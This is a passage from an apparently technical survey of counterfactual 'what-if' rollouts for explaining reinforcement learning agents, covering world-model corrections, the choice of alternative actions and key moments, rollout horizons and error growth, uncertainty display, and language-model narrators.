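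These gains are only estimates from the model. The expected improvement can never be negative, because the search can keep every recorded action. Tsirtsis and colleagues say that the usefulness of the explanations depends crucially on the causal model, and they did not show the explanations to the therapists. The method explains how an outcome could have been better, but not why the therapist, or an agent in the therapist's place, chose those actions.

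### Carrying the observed disturbance over

Gumbel-max models need a short list of possible states. For boats and robots, whose positions vary continuously, *Counterfactual World Models* proposes a simpler rule:

outcome under the alternative ≈ observed outcome + predicted outcome of the alternative − predicted outcome of the action taken

Suppose a world model predicts that a boat will travel 10 metres in whichever direction it heads. The boat heads north and ends up 10 metres north and 3 metres east, because of a current that the model cannot observe. An ordinary world model predicts that heading east would have taken the boat 10 metres east. The rule keeps the 3 metres of drift and predicts 13 metres east.

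This rule works if the action and the disturbance act as separate forces. Over a short step, each then affects the other only through the small change in position it has already caused. The paper proves that the error, relative to the variation due to the disturbance, shrinks with the square of the step's duration. The rule fails if the disturbance scales the action. For example, if a worn motor delivers 80% of every command, a command to move 10 metres produces 8, a shortfall of 2. For a command of 5 metres, the rule subtracts the same 2 and predicts 3, but the motor would produce 4.

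The experiments used simulators, which can replay the same disturbance under another action and so supply the true counterfactual. The predictors' training data contained no such pairs of outcomes. On four simulated tasks, including a robot hand and a ball in a cup, the corrected predictions accounted for 86–96% of the variance in the true outcomes, compared with 38–46% without the correction. A predictor with the exact simulator and the full starting state, but without the observed outcome, reached only about 50%. When the researchers swapped in outcomes from other disturbances, the figure fell to between −15% and 6%, so the benefit came from information about the particular disturbance behind each observed outcome. (A negative figure means that the predictions were worse than always guessing the average.) For an underwater vehicle, reaching 90–94% took sixteen times as much training data.

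The rule also failed where the theory predicted it would. When a fault scaled the robot hand's commands, the correction reduced accuracy from 41–42% to 11% or less. When a pusher might or might not touch a block, the correction was worse than ignoring the outcome, even with exact predictions. Recorded data can reveal some of these cases in advance, for example if larger commands produce more varied outcomes, but it cannot show that a case is safe.

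*Counterfactual World Models* also tests whether better what-if answers lead to better choices. After seeing one outcome, a planner had to find the command that would have reached a given goal under the same disturbance. It succeeded in 35–69% of events with the correction and in 9–25% without it. A planner that had the true simulator but did not know the outcome succeeded in 14–23%. The correction also improved later commands when a fault persisted over three steps, but it made little difference when each step had a new random disturbance, because one disturbance did not help predict the next. These tests were all in simulation and covered single transitions, so the work does not yet provide long what-if rollouts, in which prediction errors could also build up.

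### Replaying an episode with the same obstacles

*Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, 2026) produces multi-step rollouts. Its counterfactual world model takes the recorded transition as an additional input and predicts how that transition would have differed under another action. At each time step, the altered run reuses the noise from the same time step of the real run, even after the two have diverged.

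Kim, Abbasov and colleagues use the Chrome browser's dinosaur game as one of their test environments. In the game, cacti and birds appear at random, and the dinosaur must jump or duck. When an ordinary world model predicts what would have happened if the dinosaur had jumped, it may generate new obstacles. To prevent this, the researchers use a diffusion model, which generates an image by gradually removing noise. They run it backwards to find the noise that corresponds to the recorded frame, then forwards from that noise with "jump" in place of "stand". The error in the imagined obstacles was 2.34, compared with 9.57 for the ordinary model.

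These models were built to train agents rather than to explain them. Comparing actions under the same chance events makes it easier to learn which action helped. Over fifteen training runs, agents trained with the counterfactual model hit 3.8% of obstacles on average, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary model. A few bad runs probably account for much of this gap, because the ordinary model's results varied widely (±14.1).

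Kim, Abbasov and colleagues can largely disregard the ambiguity between mechanisms during training. They prove that any causal model that matches the transition probabilities gives the right policy update on average, just as the wet floor and the wind both average to 0.30. The proof does not cover explanations of a single episode, where the user asks about one row of the table rather than the average.

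They also distinguish visible noise, which the recorded transition reveals, from hidden noise, such as the result of a gamble that nobody played. This distinction helps to decide when to trust a counterfactual rollout. In another of their experiments, the noise is visible because several agents share a penalty equal to the sum of their individual errors. If the total is 50 and an agent knows that its own error contributed 9, the others contributed 41, so a perfect move would have left a penalty of 41. The agent can work this out without assuming anything about how the others choose. Obstacles that appear regardless of the dinosaur's action are also visible noise. The slip is partly hidden, because a safe step right does not reveal whether a step up would have been safe.

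### When different luck misleads the viewer

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, July 2026) calls the underlying requirement the same-world constraint. If a robot had grasped an object from another side, the object might have moved differently afterward, but its mass and friction should be the same. A model can produce two realistic rollouts and still break this rule if the object's mass or friction differs between them. The difference between the rollouts then no longer measures the effect of the grasp.

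In the slippery grid, a viewer who sees the real step to the right beside one fresh simulation of "up" will see "up" slip three times in ten and will naturally blame the action. If a wet floor causes the slips, then u is below 0.2 in two thirds of those cases, and the agent would have slipped going right as well. A simple safeguard is to also show a fresh rerun of the agent's own action. "Right" would slip in one rerun out of five, so the viewer could see how much of the contrast might be luck. Showing many fresh runs also works, provided the caption presents them as general risks and not as an account of this episode.

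If nobody knows the mechanism, the roadmap recommends reporting uncertainty or bounds instead of presenting a single trajectory as certain. For the grid, that means telling the user that "up" would have slipped with a probability between 0.125 and 0.375.

Keeping chance fixed can mislead a viewer who wants to know the agent's reasons. Suppose wind causes the slips and the agent slips going right. A faithful replay shows that "up" would have been safe, so the viewer may conclude that the agent chose badly. But the agent could not observe u before it moved, and "up" is riskier overall, with a slip chance of 0.30 compared with 0.20 for "right". If training has made the agent's Q-values accurate, they average over all the values u might take and so reflect these chances. Fresh simulations, repeated often enough to show the same chances, are therefore closer to what the agent had learned than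 a faithful replay is.

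## Which alternative action to show, and at which moment

At the start of the three-by-three grid, the Q-values were 4 for "right" and 1 for "up". If a move into the outer wall leaves the agent where it is, that move only delays the agent by one step before it takes the lower route. Its Q-value is then 0.5³ × 16 = 2, which makes it the second-best action. A what-if rollout of that action shows the agent taking the same route and arriving one step later. A user who wonders about the upper route would need a rollout of "up", the agent's worst action.

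### What each kind of foil can answer

| Foil | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| The agent's second-best action | What would the agent do if its first choice were unavailable? |
| The agent's worst action | How much could go wrong at this moment? |
| An action the user names | What would have happened if the agent had done what I expected? |
| A whole alternative policy | How do these two agents differ? |
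| A sequence found by search | How could the agent have done better, or avoided a failure? |

COViz, the method in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, shows the agent's second-best action as the alternative. Amitai and colleagues assume that this is the agent's most likely alternative and often the most informative contrast for non-experts. The grid is one counterexample. Another is an agent that steers by small degrees, because its second-best action will usually be a nearly identical angle. The algorithm also accepts the worst action or one that the user picks, but the authors leave those options for later work.

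The second-best action has the advantage of coming from the agent's own Q-values. The agent gave it a lower value than the action it chose, which is evidence of how the agent ranked the two actions, but not that it foresaw the events in the rollout.

A whole policy can also serve as the foil. Amitai and Amir (2021), in *I Don't Think So*, run one agent and, at every state it reaches, look up what a second agent would have done. The agents then swap roles. *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) takes each state where two policies disagree, runs each policy from there for k steps, and compares the final states. Comparing policies helps an engineer choose between two versions of a driving agent. It explains less about why either version drives as it does, since the other version's preferences played no part in its decisions.

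### How COViz chooses its moments

COViz extends the two-agent method to a single agent. In the experiments, the agent drove a car on a simulated highway and could move left, move right, speed up, slow down or do nothing. At every state the agent visits, the algorithm does the following:

1. It looks up the agent's best and second-best actions.
2. It forces the second-best action and then lets the policy choose the moves until the rollout is k states long.
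3. It restores the simulator to the original state, takes the agent's own action and moves on to the next state.

After the runs end, the algorithm pairs each what-if rollout with the states the agent actually visited next. Amitai and colleagues used k = 7 and 200 runs. At 80 steps per run, this would require 560 extra simulated steps per run, or 112,000 in total. The computer has to simulate these steps only once, before anyone watches.

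Nobody could watch all these pairs, so COViz ranks the moments by

importance = |V(fact state after k steps) − V(foil state after k steps)|

where V is the return that the agent expects from a state onward. For an agent with Q-values, this is the highest Q-value in that state. The study showed the top four moments for each agent. A limit on shared states kept one incident from filling several clips.

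Suppose that an agent earns 8 per step for driving in the right-hand lane, with a discount factor of 0.9, and that the algorithm has to rank three moments:

- A: The road is empty. The foil moves one lane left, and the agent returns on the next step.
- B: A gap in the traffic is closing. The foil slows down and gets stuck behind a lorry.
- C: The agent follows a slow car. The foil overtakes it, which costs some lane reward but leads to a clear road.

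| Moment | Reward lost during the foil's 7 steps | V after fact | V after foil | COViz importance | Q-value gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 80 | 79 | 1 | 8.5 |
| B | 1 | 80 | 68 | 12 | 6.7 |
| C | 5 | 70 | 76 | 6 | 2.1 |

COViz ranks the moments B, C, A. The last column shows how far the Q-value of the agent's choice exceeds that of the foil, and would rank them A, B, C. If the agent's values are accurate and the traffic is predictable, the two measures are related by

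Q-value gap = reward lost during the k steps + γᵏ × (V after fact − V after foil)

With γᵏ = 0.9⁷ = 0.478, moment A has a gap of 8 + 0.478 × 1 = 8.5. Almost all of it comes from a single step outside the preferred lane. COViz ignores rewards along the way and compares only where the two futures end, so it ranks this moment last.

The formula also drops the sign of the difference. At moment C, the foil ends in a state that the agent values more highly than the one it reached. A viewer may conclude that the agent should have overtaken, although the 5 points lost on the way outweigh the later gain of 0.478 × 6 = 2.9. A caption giving the rewards along both paths would prevent this mistake.

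Because V is the agent's own estimate, the ranking partly reflects how the agent values its situation. This makes the ranking informative about the agent but poor at detecting dangers the agent overlooks. For example, if the agent assigns a high value to tailgating, a foil that leads to tailgating may receive an importance close to zero.

### When the agent returns to its path

Amitai and colleagues also tried ranking moments by the Q-value gap between the best and second-best actions, but the resulting pairs of rollouts were almost identical. When the second-best action is much worse, the agent has a strong incentive to undo it immediately. They note that this depends on the domain, since losing a queen in chess can't be undone the way a lane change can.

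A nearly identical pair of trajectories still accurately shows that one wrong move would have done little lasting harm. But it doesn't help someone who wants to know why the agent prefers the right-hand lane, because the car spends hardly any time in the other lane. Ranking by the final states keeps such pairs out of a summary, but it doesn't help a user who asks about a particular moment when the agent would recover quickly.

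As a remedy, Amitai and colleagues suggest that future work force several actions in a row. In the grid, a single forced step up leaves the agent with two equally good ways to the exit, so it may turn back. Two forced steps put it in the top left corner, where the exit is three moves away by the upper route and five by the lower one. The agent then continues along the upper route, so the viewer gets to see it.

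Someone still has to choose the sequence. With five actions, there are 125 sequences of three moves, and repeating one action may steer the car off the road. A fixed sequence also can't respond to events, so if the car ahead brakes, the simulated car may hit it. The viewer may then blame the lane for a crash the agent would have avoided. The foil policy of van der Waa and colleagues reduces this risk because the agent still chooses each move, with a bias towards the user's request.

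Forcing more actions also makes a rollout correspond less closely to the agent's estimates. The Q-value of "up" is the estimated return from moving up once and then following the agent's own policy, so a rollout with one forced action shows the kind of future that the estimate covers. The agent has no Q-value at the start for "up, then up again". A rollout of those two moves can show where the upper route leads, but the agent never compared that sequence with its own choice.

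### Searching for a sequence that avoids a failure

When an agent has crashed, the user may not have a foil in mind and may simply want to know what would have prevented the crash. Gajcin and Dusparic (2024), in *ACTER*, search for an answer among alternatives to the last k actions. The user or developer first supplies a function that marks each state as a failure or not. The search then looks for sequences with five properties:

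- Validity: the sequence avoids the failure under the same chance events as in the real episode.
- Proximity: its actions are close to the original ones.
- Sparsity: it changes few actions.
- Certainty: it would also avoid the failure under other chance events, such as different behaviour by other drivers. (Gajcin and Dusparic call this "stochastic uncertainty", although a high score is good.)
- Recency: its changes come shortly before the failure.

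ACTER requires every alternative to be valid and trades off the other criteria against one another. Suppose a car crashes after five actions. One valid alternative changes only the last action and would prevent the crash in 60% of other traffic conditions. A second changes two earlier actions and would prevent it in 95%. Each has an advantage over the other, so ACTER keeps both. It discards a third that changes two earlier actions and works in only 50%, because the first is better in every respect. The search uses an algorithm called NSGA-II, which starts from slightly altered copies of the original sequence, then recombines and mutates them. It keeps an alternative unless another is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. The user can then choose between a small correction and a more reliable one.

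Gajcin and Dusparic tested ACTER on 247 highway crashes. It found a sequence of actions that avoided the crash in 89% of cases, and these sequences had an average certainty of 0.85. The comparison methods changed only one action, at a moment that some measure had marked as important, and they avoided between 15% and 53% of the crashes. Changing the action when the Q-values were most spread out avoided only 23%. The best of these methods, at 53%, changed the action when no action had a clearly higher Q-value than the others.

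The pattern reversed in a second task, in which an agent waters and harvests a tomato plant. Changing an action where the Q-values were widely spread saved 92% of the plants that had died, while changing one where the agent was uncertain saved none. Plants often died because the agent harvested too late, and a single earlier harvest was enough to prevent this. So no single measure of importance finds the decisive moment in both tasks. ACTER saved every plant, but its reported certainty was 0, the same as for the comparison methods that found any solution. By the paper's definition, this means the rescues would not have worked reliably in other weather.

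Including the replacement action in ACTER's explanations did not make people better at diagnosing crashes. Gajcin and Dusparic divided 60 participants into two groups and showed each group ten crashes. One group saw which action to change and what to replace it with, while the other saw only which action to change. On nine new crashes without explanations, the first group identified the action to change in 42.6% of cases and found a correction in 17.0%, compared with 42.2% and 18.5% for the second group. The first group reported significantly more confidence and rated its explanations as more useful and actionable. Since there was no group without explanations, the study can't show whether either kind helped.

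Counting changed actions works poorly when actions are continuous quantities such as insulin doses. *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (Dong, Zhang and Feng, 2025) instead adds up the relative change at every step, so raising a dose from 1.0 to 1.5 counts as roughly 0.5. The method searches for the smallest total change that yields more reward than the original sequence. It can also follow rules, such as a doctor's instruction to give a fixed dose whenever blood glucose falls below a certain level. In the paper's example, the method raises the reward for an hour of treatment from 12.8 to 13.7.

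These methods, like the search for better therapy sessions by Tsirtsis and colleagues, do not explain why the agent acted as it did. They can suggest where to look for a fault, but confirming one requires further tests of the agent.

### Whether a contrast helps at all

All these methods assume that people benefit from seeing an alternative. The maze experiment by Narayanan and colleagues gives reason to question this. Participants predicted an agent's moves from complete or contrastive decision trees. For the contrastive trees, they memorised the policy of a player called Alice, who goes up in the lower half of a 20 × 20 maze, goes down in the upper half, and stays put if blocked. Wherever the agent would do the same as Alice, the contrastive tree showed only "same as Alice".

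Small trees had four or five end points, and large ones had nine or ten. Each participant answered eight questions, one with each type of tree in each of four combinations of sizes:

| Complete tree | Contrastive tree | Response time | Perceived difficulty | Correct answers (complete / contrastive) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | No significant difference | Complete easier | 86% / 80% |
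| Small | Large | Complete faster | Complete easier | 83% / 72% |
| Large | Small | No significant difference | No significant difference | 84% / 92% |
| Large | Large | Complete faster | No significant difference | 90% / 80% |

None of the differences in accuracy was significant. Halfway through, 98% of participants passed a check on Alice's policy, so forgetting it is unlikely to explain the contrastive trees' weak results.

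The experiment has limits. Narayanan and colleagues excluded 36 of their 87 recruits for failing the practice questions. They kept the complete trees small enough to fit on a screen, and suspect that contrasts may do better against much larger trees. The agent also followed randomly generated rules, so its departures from Alice's policy could not reveal any goal. Unlike these trees, a pair of rollouts shows both halves of the comparison, but it takes longer to watch than one rollout. A fair test of what-if rollouts would therefore have the control group watch ordinary clips of the agent for the same amount of time.

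A contrast may work better if it addresses a mistake that people are likely to make. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, asked 628 participants to choose exercises for fictional people. A simulated AI recommended an exercise, and some participants also saw why it was better than an alternative. The researchers predicted a likely wrong answer from other people's choices and used it as the alternative, so participants did not have to name one.

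On later questions without AI help, participants who had seen predicted foils answered 47% correctly, after adjustment for their earlier scores, compared with 39% for those given explanations without a foil and 32% for those who had received no AI help. Participants shown random foils scored 41%, which was only marginally different from the score with predicted foils (p = 0.09). Those shown foils based on their own first answers scored 43%, which was not significantly different. The result suggests that a well-chosen contrast can teach people something about a task. It doesn't show whether a contrast can also teach them about an agent's policy, because the participants were learning to choose exercises rather than to predict an agent, and the explanations contained no simulated futures.

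### Making the same choice look wise or foolish

Suppose an agent driving a car changes lanes and collects a reward of 10 over the next few seconds. Its second-best action would have collected 9, its worst would have caused a crash, and a search finds a sequence of actions that would have collected 12. Even if these rollouts are all accurate, a company selling the car could show the crash and say that the agent avoided it, while a lawyer suing the company could show the searched sequence and say that the agent missed a better option.

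Some methods define the foil in a way that biases viewers against the agent. Dong and colleagues accept only sequences that earn more reward than the agent did, so a viewer who sees only these will always see the agent do worse. Using the worst action as the foil creates the opposite bias, since almost any choice looks good compared with a crash.

A contrast can also leave out the correct option. When the simulated AI in the exercise study was wrong, the foil was wrong too, so the explanation compared two bad answers. Participants followed the wrong advice 58% of the time, both with predicted foils and with explanations that had no foil.

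The choice of moments has a similar effect. If 200 runs last 80 steps each, COViz picks four moments out of 16,000, and a viewer could easily mistake them for typical driving. Picking the highest-scoring moments also favours those where the agent's value estimates happen to have large errors. Amitai and colleagues also tried drawing states at random from the runs, which represents ordinary behaviour better, but when those states were uninformative, participants who saw only rollouts did worse than chance.

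One safeguard is to fix the rule for choosing foils and moments before looking at the outcomes, and to tell the viewer the rule. With only five actions, the explanation can also list the result of each and give the foil's rank. For tasks with several objectives, Saulières describes work by Sukkerd and colleagues in automated planning that compares the chosen policy with Pareto-optimal alternatives, which cannot improve on one objective without doing worse on another. For a driving agent, such a foil might be faster but less comfortable, which would show the viewer what the agent's policy gains and gives up.

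## How far ahead to look and in what terms to describe the outcome

A what-if rollout has to stop somewhere, and the stopping point can change which action looks better. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, give the example of a drone that can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount factor of 0.95, its expected rewards over the first five steps are:

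- down: 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81 (total 3.52)
- up: 0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26 (total 3.26)

A clip of four steps shows three coins on the way down and nothing on the way up, so going up looks pointless. A fifth step shows the chest, and both routes are then worth 4 points. The drone chooses the coins only because they come sooner.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* used seven steps for the highway because fewer left too little time for the difference between outcomes to appear, while more gave later states a greater influence on what the viewer saw. If the car changes lanes at step 1 and brakes for a lorry at step 20, the braking is mostly a response to the lorry rather than to the lane change. If the rollout comes from a learned world model, the lorry may also be a prediction error.

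### What lies beyond the clip

The discount factor γ gives a first estimate of how much of the agent's future a clip covers. A reward t steps ahead has weight γᵗ, so a clip of the first k steps covers a share 1 − γᵏ of the total weight.

| Discount factor | Weight outside a seven-step clip | Steps needed to cover 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 4 |
| 0.9 | 48% | 22 |
| 0.95 | 70% | 45 |
| 0.99 | 93% | 230 |

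Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, express the same point as a bound. If every reward lies between −1 and 1, an explanation that stops after H steps omits at most γᴴ/(1 − γ) of the value, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99 and H = 7, the bound is about 93 out of a largest possible value of 100.

These figures measure how much a clip could omit, and it may omit less. In the three-by-three grid, both routes reach the exit within five moves, so a seven-step clip omits nothing. On a highway, the car may be back in its old lane behind the same lorry after six steps, and from then on fact and foil are the same. Ideally, a clip should run until the two futures have rejoined or reached the events that make them differ.

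If that takes too long, a number can replace the rest. At moment B of the highway example in the previous section, where slowing down left the car stuck behind a lorry, the Q-value gap was 6.7. Only 1 point of it came from the seven steps, and the other 5.7 came from the difference between the final states. A caption could give both figures. Towers and colleagues build this split into the agent by retraining its network to output the expected reward for each of the next N steps, plus one number for all later steps. The outputs add up to the ordinary Q-value. For long tasks, each output can cover several steps, so that six outputs cover thirty steps in groups of five, but they then don't show when rewards arrive within each group.

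### How a small prediction error grows

A world model makes a small error at each step and then uses its own prediction as the starting point for the next one. Let e be the largest error in a single step. Let L be the factor by which the dynamics can stretch a gap between two nearby states when the agent takes the same action in both. If the prediction is off by E after some number of steps, it is off by at most L × E + e one step later. Starting from no error, this gives e, then e(1 + L), then e(1 + L + L²), and after k steps

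error ≤ e (Lᵏ − 1)/(L − 1)

Suppose that e is 0.01 of a tile and L is 1.2. After 10 steps the bound is 0.26 tiles, so one can usually still tell which tile the agent is on. After 20 steps it is 1.87 tiles, which is too large to tell a trap from the safe tile next to it. If L is 1, the bound grows only in proportion to the number of steps and reaches 0.2 tiles after 20. If L is 0.8, it never exceeds 0.05 tiles.

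*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits a bound of this kind to Asadi and colleagues. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) proves a version for models that predict in a latent space, a compressed internal code for the state. The bound is a worst case, and real errors may partly cancel. But it assumes a fixed sequence of actions, whereas in a what-if rollout the policy picks each action based on the predicted state. A tiny error can then make the agent pass a wall on the left instead of the right, after which the predicted and true futures have little in common.

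### Error growth in recent world models

In *SmallWorlds*, Li, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained four kinds of world model on randomly collected runs, gave each one ten real steps, and had it predict the next 90. MoSim's error started relatively low but grew exponentially, while the other three models' errors changed less as the horizon lengthened. In a task with a spinning object, the error even fell, probably because the object came to rest and was then easy to predict. Over 90 steps, MoSim was the most accurate of the four on three of the four physics tasks reported but the least accurate on two Atari games, so a model's accuracy on one task is weak evidence of how far one can trust it on another.

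Many world models are built for much shorter rollouts. *HaM-World* (2026) lists horizons of five to eight steps for its own planner and for two well-known systems, TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3. In a simulated running task, DreamerV3's error rose from 13.3 at three steps to 24.6 at seven, while TD-MPC2's rose only from 4.3 to 4.5. These are errors in latent codes, so the growth within each system is more informative than the comparison between them. HaM-World's own model had the lowest error on all four core tasks at three steps, but on none of them at 20. Its developers consider this acceptable because the planner restarts from a real observation after every real step. A what-if rollout has no real observations to correct it, because the foil never happened. A model that is accurate enough for choosing actions may therefore be too inaccurate for explaining them.

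Other measurements also show error growing as a model predicts further ahead. In *Tape* (2026), the error of a DreamerV3-style model was about four times larger by 16 steps. In *SkyJEPA* (2026), which predicts the flight of quadrotor drones, a baseline model's error more than doubled when it had to build on its own predictions instead of receiving the real state at each step. *Fast LeWorldModel* (2026) slows this growth by predicting each future state from the starting state and all the actions up to then. That suits a foil with a fixed list of actions, such as "right, right, up", but it's less convenient when the policy needs each predicted state to choose the next action.

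The direction of the errors matters as much as their size. *Dreamer-SAC* (2026) replayed recorded driving actions through a world model and found that the model predicted too many extreme negative rewards, which correspond to collisions and leaving the road. A what-if rollout from such a model could show a crash that the alternative action would not have caused, making the agent's own choice look better than it was.

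Some errors are at least obvious. In *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026), one comparison model's images were severely corrupted by step 100 in three robot tasks. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, describe errors that are harder to notice because the video still looks realistic. They trained a world model on 200 tasks and found three kinds of failure:

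- The model misreads the scene before it predicts anything, for example by replacing the walls of an unfamiliar maze with those of one from training.
- It ignores the action and generates a plausible future that would look much the same whatever the agent did.
- It produces impossible events as the rollout continues, such as a ball in Pong jumping back into play after a point.

A model whose predictions barely depend on the action is especially harmful in a what-if rollout, because fact and foil come out nearly identical and the viewer concludes that the choice made no difference. Hansen and Wang test for this by shuffling the actions and checking whether the prediction error rises. They also find that failures occur mostly where training data are sparse, as they often are for foils.

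### Showing how uncertain a rollout is

One common way to estimate uncertainty is to train an ensemble of world models that differ, for example, in their random starting weights, and to run the same foil through each. The models tend to agree where they had plenty of training data and to diverge elsewhere. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) calls ensembles of five inadequate for long rollouts and uses 100 models. A single generative model can also produce several futures from different random seeds. Hansen and Wang found that the spread between such samples, adjusted for the amount of motion in the scene, tracked the actual error on about 9,000 held-out sequences.

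A viewer needs to know whether the spread in sampled futures comes from chance in the environment or from uncertainty in the model. Suppose 30 of 100 sampled futures end in a trap. If the floor is slippery and the model is accurate, the risk is roughly 30%. If the floor is firm and 30 members of an ensemble have learned the wrong layout, the true risk is either 0 or 1. Sampling many futures from each member separates the two cases, and the result can be reported as a range, such as "between 10% and 40%, depending on the model". Even a narrow range can be wrong, because all the members may have learned from the same incomplete data.

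Uncertainty can also appear in the picture itself. *World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (2025) colours red the parts of a predicted video where the model's confidence is low. In one robot video, the model invented a green object in the gripper, and the red area covered it. *MEND* (2026) computes a confidence signal directly from the predicted latent code, without examples labelled as right or wrong. Such a signal could also end a clip at the first step where confidence drops below a set level, which is safer than relying on the viewer to discount the last few seconds.

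### From frames to sentences

The same rollout can reach the viewer in several forms:

| Description | What it loses | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Raw frames | Whatever is invisible, such as speed or objects out of view | Anyone, for visible events |
| Object positions | Appearance, and why a position matters | An engineer with the simulator's log |
| Named events | Anything without a name on the list | Anyone with the definitions and the states |
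| Reward components | The events that earned the reward | The developer who wrote the reward function |
| Summary text | Exact times, odds and the link to particular frames | Hardly anyone, unless each claim points to a rollout |

Coarser descriptions can stay correct despite larger model errors. A model may misplace the agent by half a tile and still correctly predict that it reaches the exit. Coarser descriptions also leave less for the viewer to work out, though they depend more on the describer's choice of terms. In the highway study by Amitai and colleagues, participants judged which of two rewards an agent prioritized. They were right 42% of the time with pairs of videos, 45% with bars showing the expected value of each reward component, and 64% with both.

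Ruggeri and colleagues work with named events. For every event, such as picking up a passenger, their method learns Q_h, the expected discounted number of occurrences from the current step up to step h. The probability of the event at exactly step h is then

P_h = (Q_h − Q_{h−1})/γʰ

The method learns these totals directly from recorded experience, including for actions the policy would not choose, so it doesn't need to chain predictions through a world model. It also covers all possible futures instead of only the most likely one. In a simulated taxi task, the average errors were tiny, but the largest error in the probability of dropping off the passenger was 0.12 for actions the policy chose and 0.44 for the others, which are the actions what-if questions are about.

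Separate probabilities also don't show which events occur in the same rollout. A taxi with a 20% chance of refuelling and a 20% chance of an empty tank might run out of fuel in the rollouts where it tries to refuel, or in those where it doesn't. Sampling a few rollouts would show which.

### When the right word tells the wrong story

A single whole number encodes the taxi's position, its fuel level and whether the passenger is on board. With 10 units of fuel, the taxi usually fetches and delivers the passenger directly, but with 9 it refuels first. Ruggeri and colleagues write that the policy "carefully ensures sufficient fuel" before leaving the station.

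This is a fair description of the rollouts. But if the policy is a plain table of Q-values, as the set-up suggests, the states with 9 and 10 units of fuel are unrelated entries, and nothing in the table represents fuel as a quantity that can run low. A different agent might estimate its remaining range and compare it with the distance to the destination. The explanation would be the same for both agents, as with the two agents in the three-by-three grid.

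If the taxi began to use two units of fuel per move, an agent that calculated its range from the current rate of use would refuel earlier, while one that followed the table would keep choosing the direct trip at 10 units until further training changed the table. It's therefore safer to write "the taxi refuels in most runs that start with 9 units" than "the taxi refuels because it knows that 9 units are not enough".

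### Language models as narrators

Language models make such stories easier to produce. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) presents AXIS, a system in which a language model queries a driving simulator before writing an explanation. The model can add or remove a vehicle, force a vehicle to carry out a manoeuvre at a given time, or look up what a vehicle was doing. The simulator runs the altered scene and returns the resulting positions, actions and rewards as text. After up to ten rounds, the model writes a final explanation.

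The evaluation cannot show that these explanations help people, because no people took part. Another language model, Claude 3.5, compared each explanation with an expert's and tried to predict the vehicle's goal and next action from four options. Its correctness ratings rose for all five narrators, by 0.2 to 0.6 points on a five-point scale. Its goal predictions improved for four narrators, but its action predictions improved for only two and got worse for the other three. Most of these accuracies had a standard error of about 0.1, so many of the differences could be due to chance. Gyevnár and colleagues also reported results from the round that Claude 3.5 rated highest for each AXIS explanation, which favours AXIS over a comparison method that made a single attempt.

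In one sample explanation, the narrator wrote that a car changed lanes because of vehicle 1, and cited two simulations in which the car stayed in its lane, one where vehicle 1 was prevented from merging and one where it was absent. These simulations are good evidence about the cause because they change the situation and observe the car's choice. Another narrator called the lane change "a deliberate way to maintain speed". That may be true, since the vehicles in this simulator use a planning algorithm, but the narrator saw only trajectories and rewards, which don't show how the car made its decision. A narrator should therefore cite a particular rollout for each claim and leave out words such as "deliberate" unless someone has tested for deliberation separately.

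### Setting the horizon and the level

The question itself should determine both settings. One workable procedure is this:

1. Name the events that would settle the question.
2. Run fact and foil until each has reached one of those events or the two have rejoined. This gives the horizon the question needs.
3. Replay recorded actions through the world model and note how many steps pass before it gets those events wrong. Include recordings of actions like the foil, if there are any.
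4. If the model fails too early, stop the clip there and report the rest as an estimate, or say that it is unknown.
5. Use the coarsest description that still contains the difference, and let the viewer open the rollouts behind it.

In one case from the taxi task, the taxi's policy is to go south, and the user asks why it doesn't go east. Each move uses one unit of fuel and has a 10% chance of getting stuck in traffic, which wastes the fuel. Delivery earns 20 points, and running out of fuel loses 100.

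The outcome depends on whether the taxi delivers the passenger or runs out of fuel. If it goes south, it most likely picks up the passenger at step 2 and delivers at step 7, with about a one-half chance of running out of fuel at step 6. If it goes east, it refuels first, so these events come later, and the expected return for going south is clearly higher only by step 29. The horizon should therefore be about 30 steps. Because the count starts at 0, a seven-step clip would end one step before the delivery. A ten-step clip would be even more misleading, because it would show a completed trip to the south and an unfinished one to the east.

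The simulator is the taxi's real environment, so model error doesn't limit the horizon, but chance affects how best to describe the outcome. The southern trip takes six moves, and all six succeed with a probability of 0.9⁶ = 0.53. A video of the most likely future would show a smooth delivery and leave out the other 47% of cases. A caption that names the possible events and their probabilities would be better. It might read: "Going south, the taxi is about equally likely to deliver the passenger around step 7 or run out of fuel just before. Going east, it refuels first. The risk of running out is similar, but the trip takes much longer." If the user had asked only how likely the southern trip is to fail, it would be enough to look seven steps ahead and report one event, running out of fuel.

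## Where the rollout comes from and whether it affects the agent's choice

A clip of a taxi's imagined trip could come from the taxi agent's own planning or from a separate simulator that the agent doesn't use to choose its actions. Whether the clip helps explain the agent's choice depends on whether the output of the program that produced it affects that choice.

What-if rollouts come from four sources:

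- the true simulator, meaning the environment in which the agent acts
- a model that someone trains separately in order to explain the agent
- a world model that helped to train the policy but does not pick actions
- a world model that the agent consults at the moment of choice

### Simulators and models outside the agent

COViz, the method in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, takes its rollouts from the true simulator. Its highway agents are model-free double deep Q-networks. At each step, the network turns 25 numbers that describe the traffic into a Q-value for each action. It does not use the what-if rollout, so the car would drive the same way without COViz. The simulator did influence the agent during training, but through rewards the agent actually received over 2,000 simulated drives.

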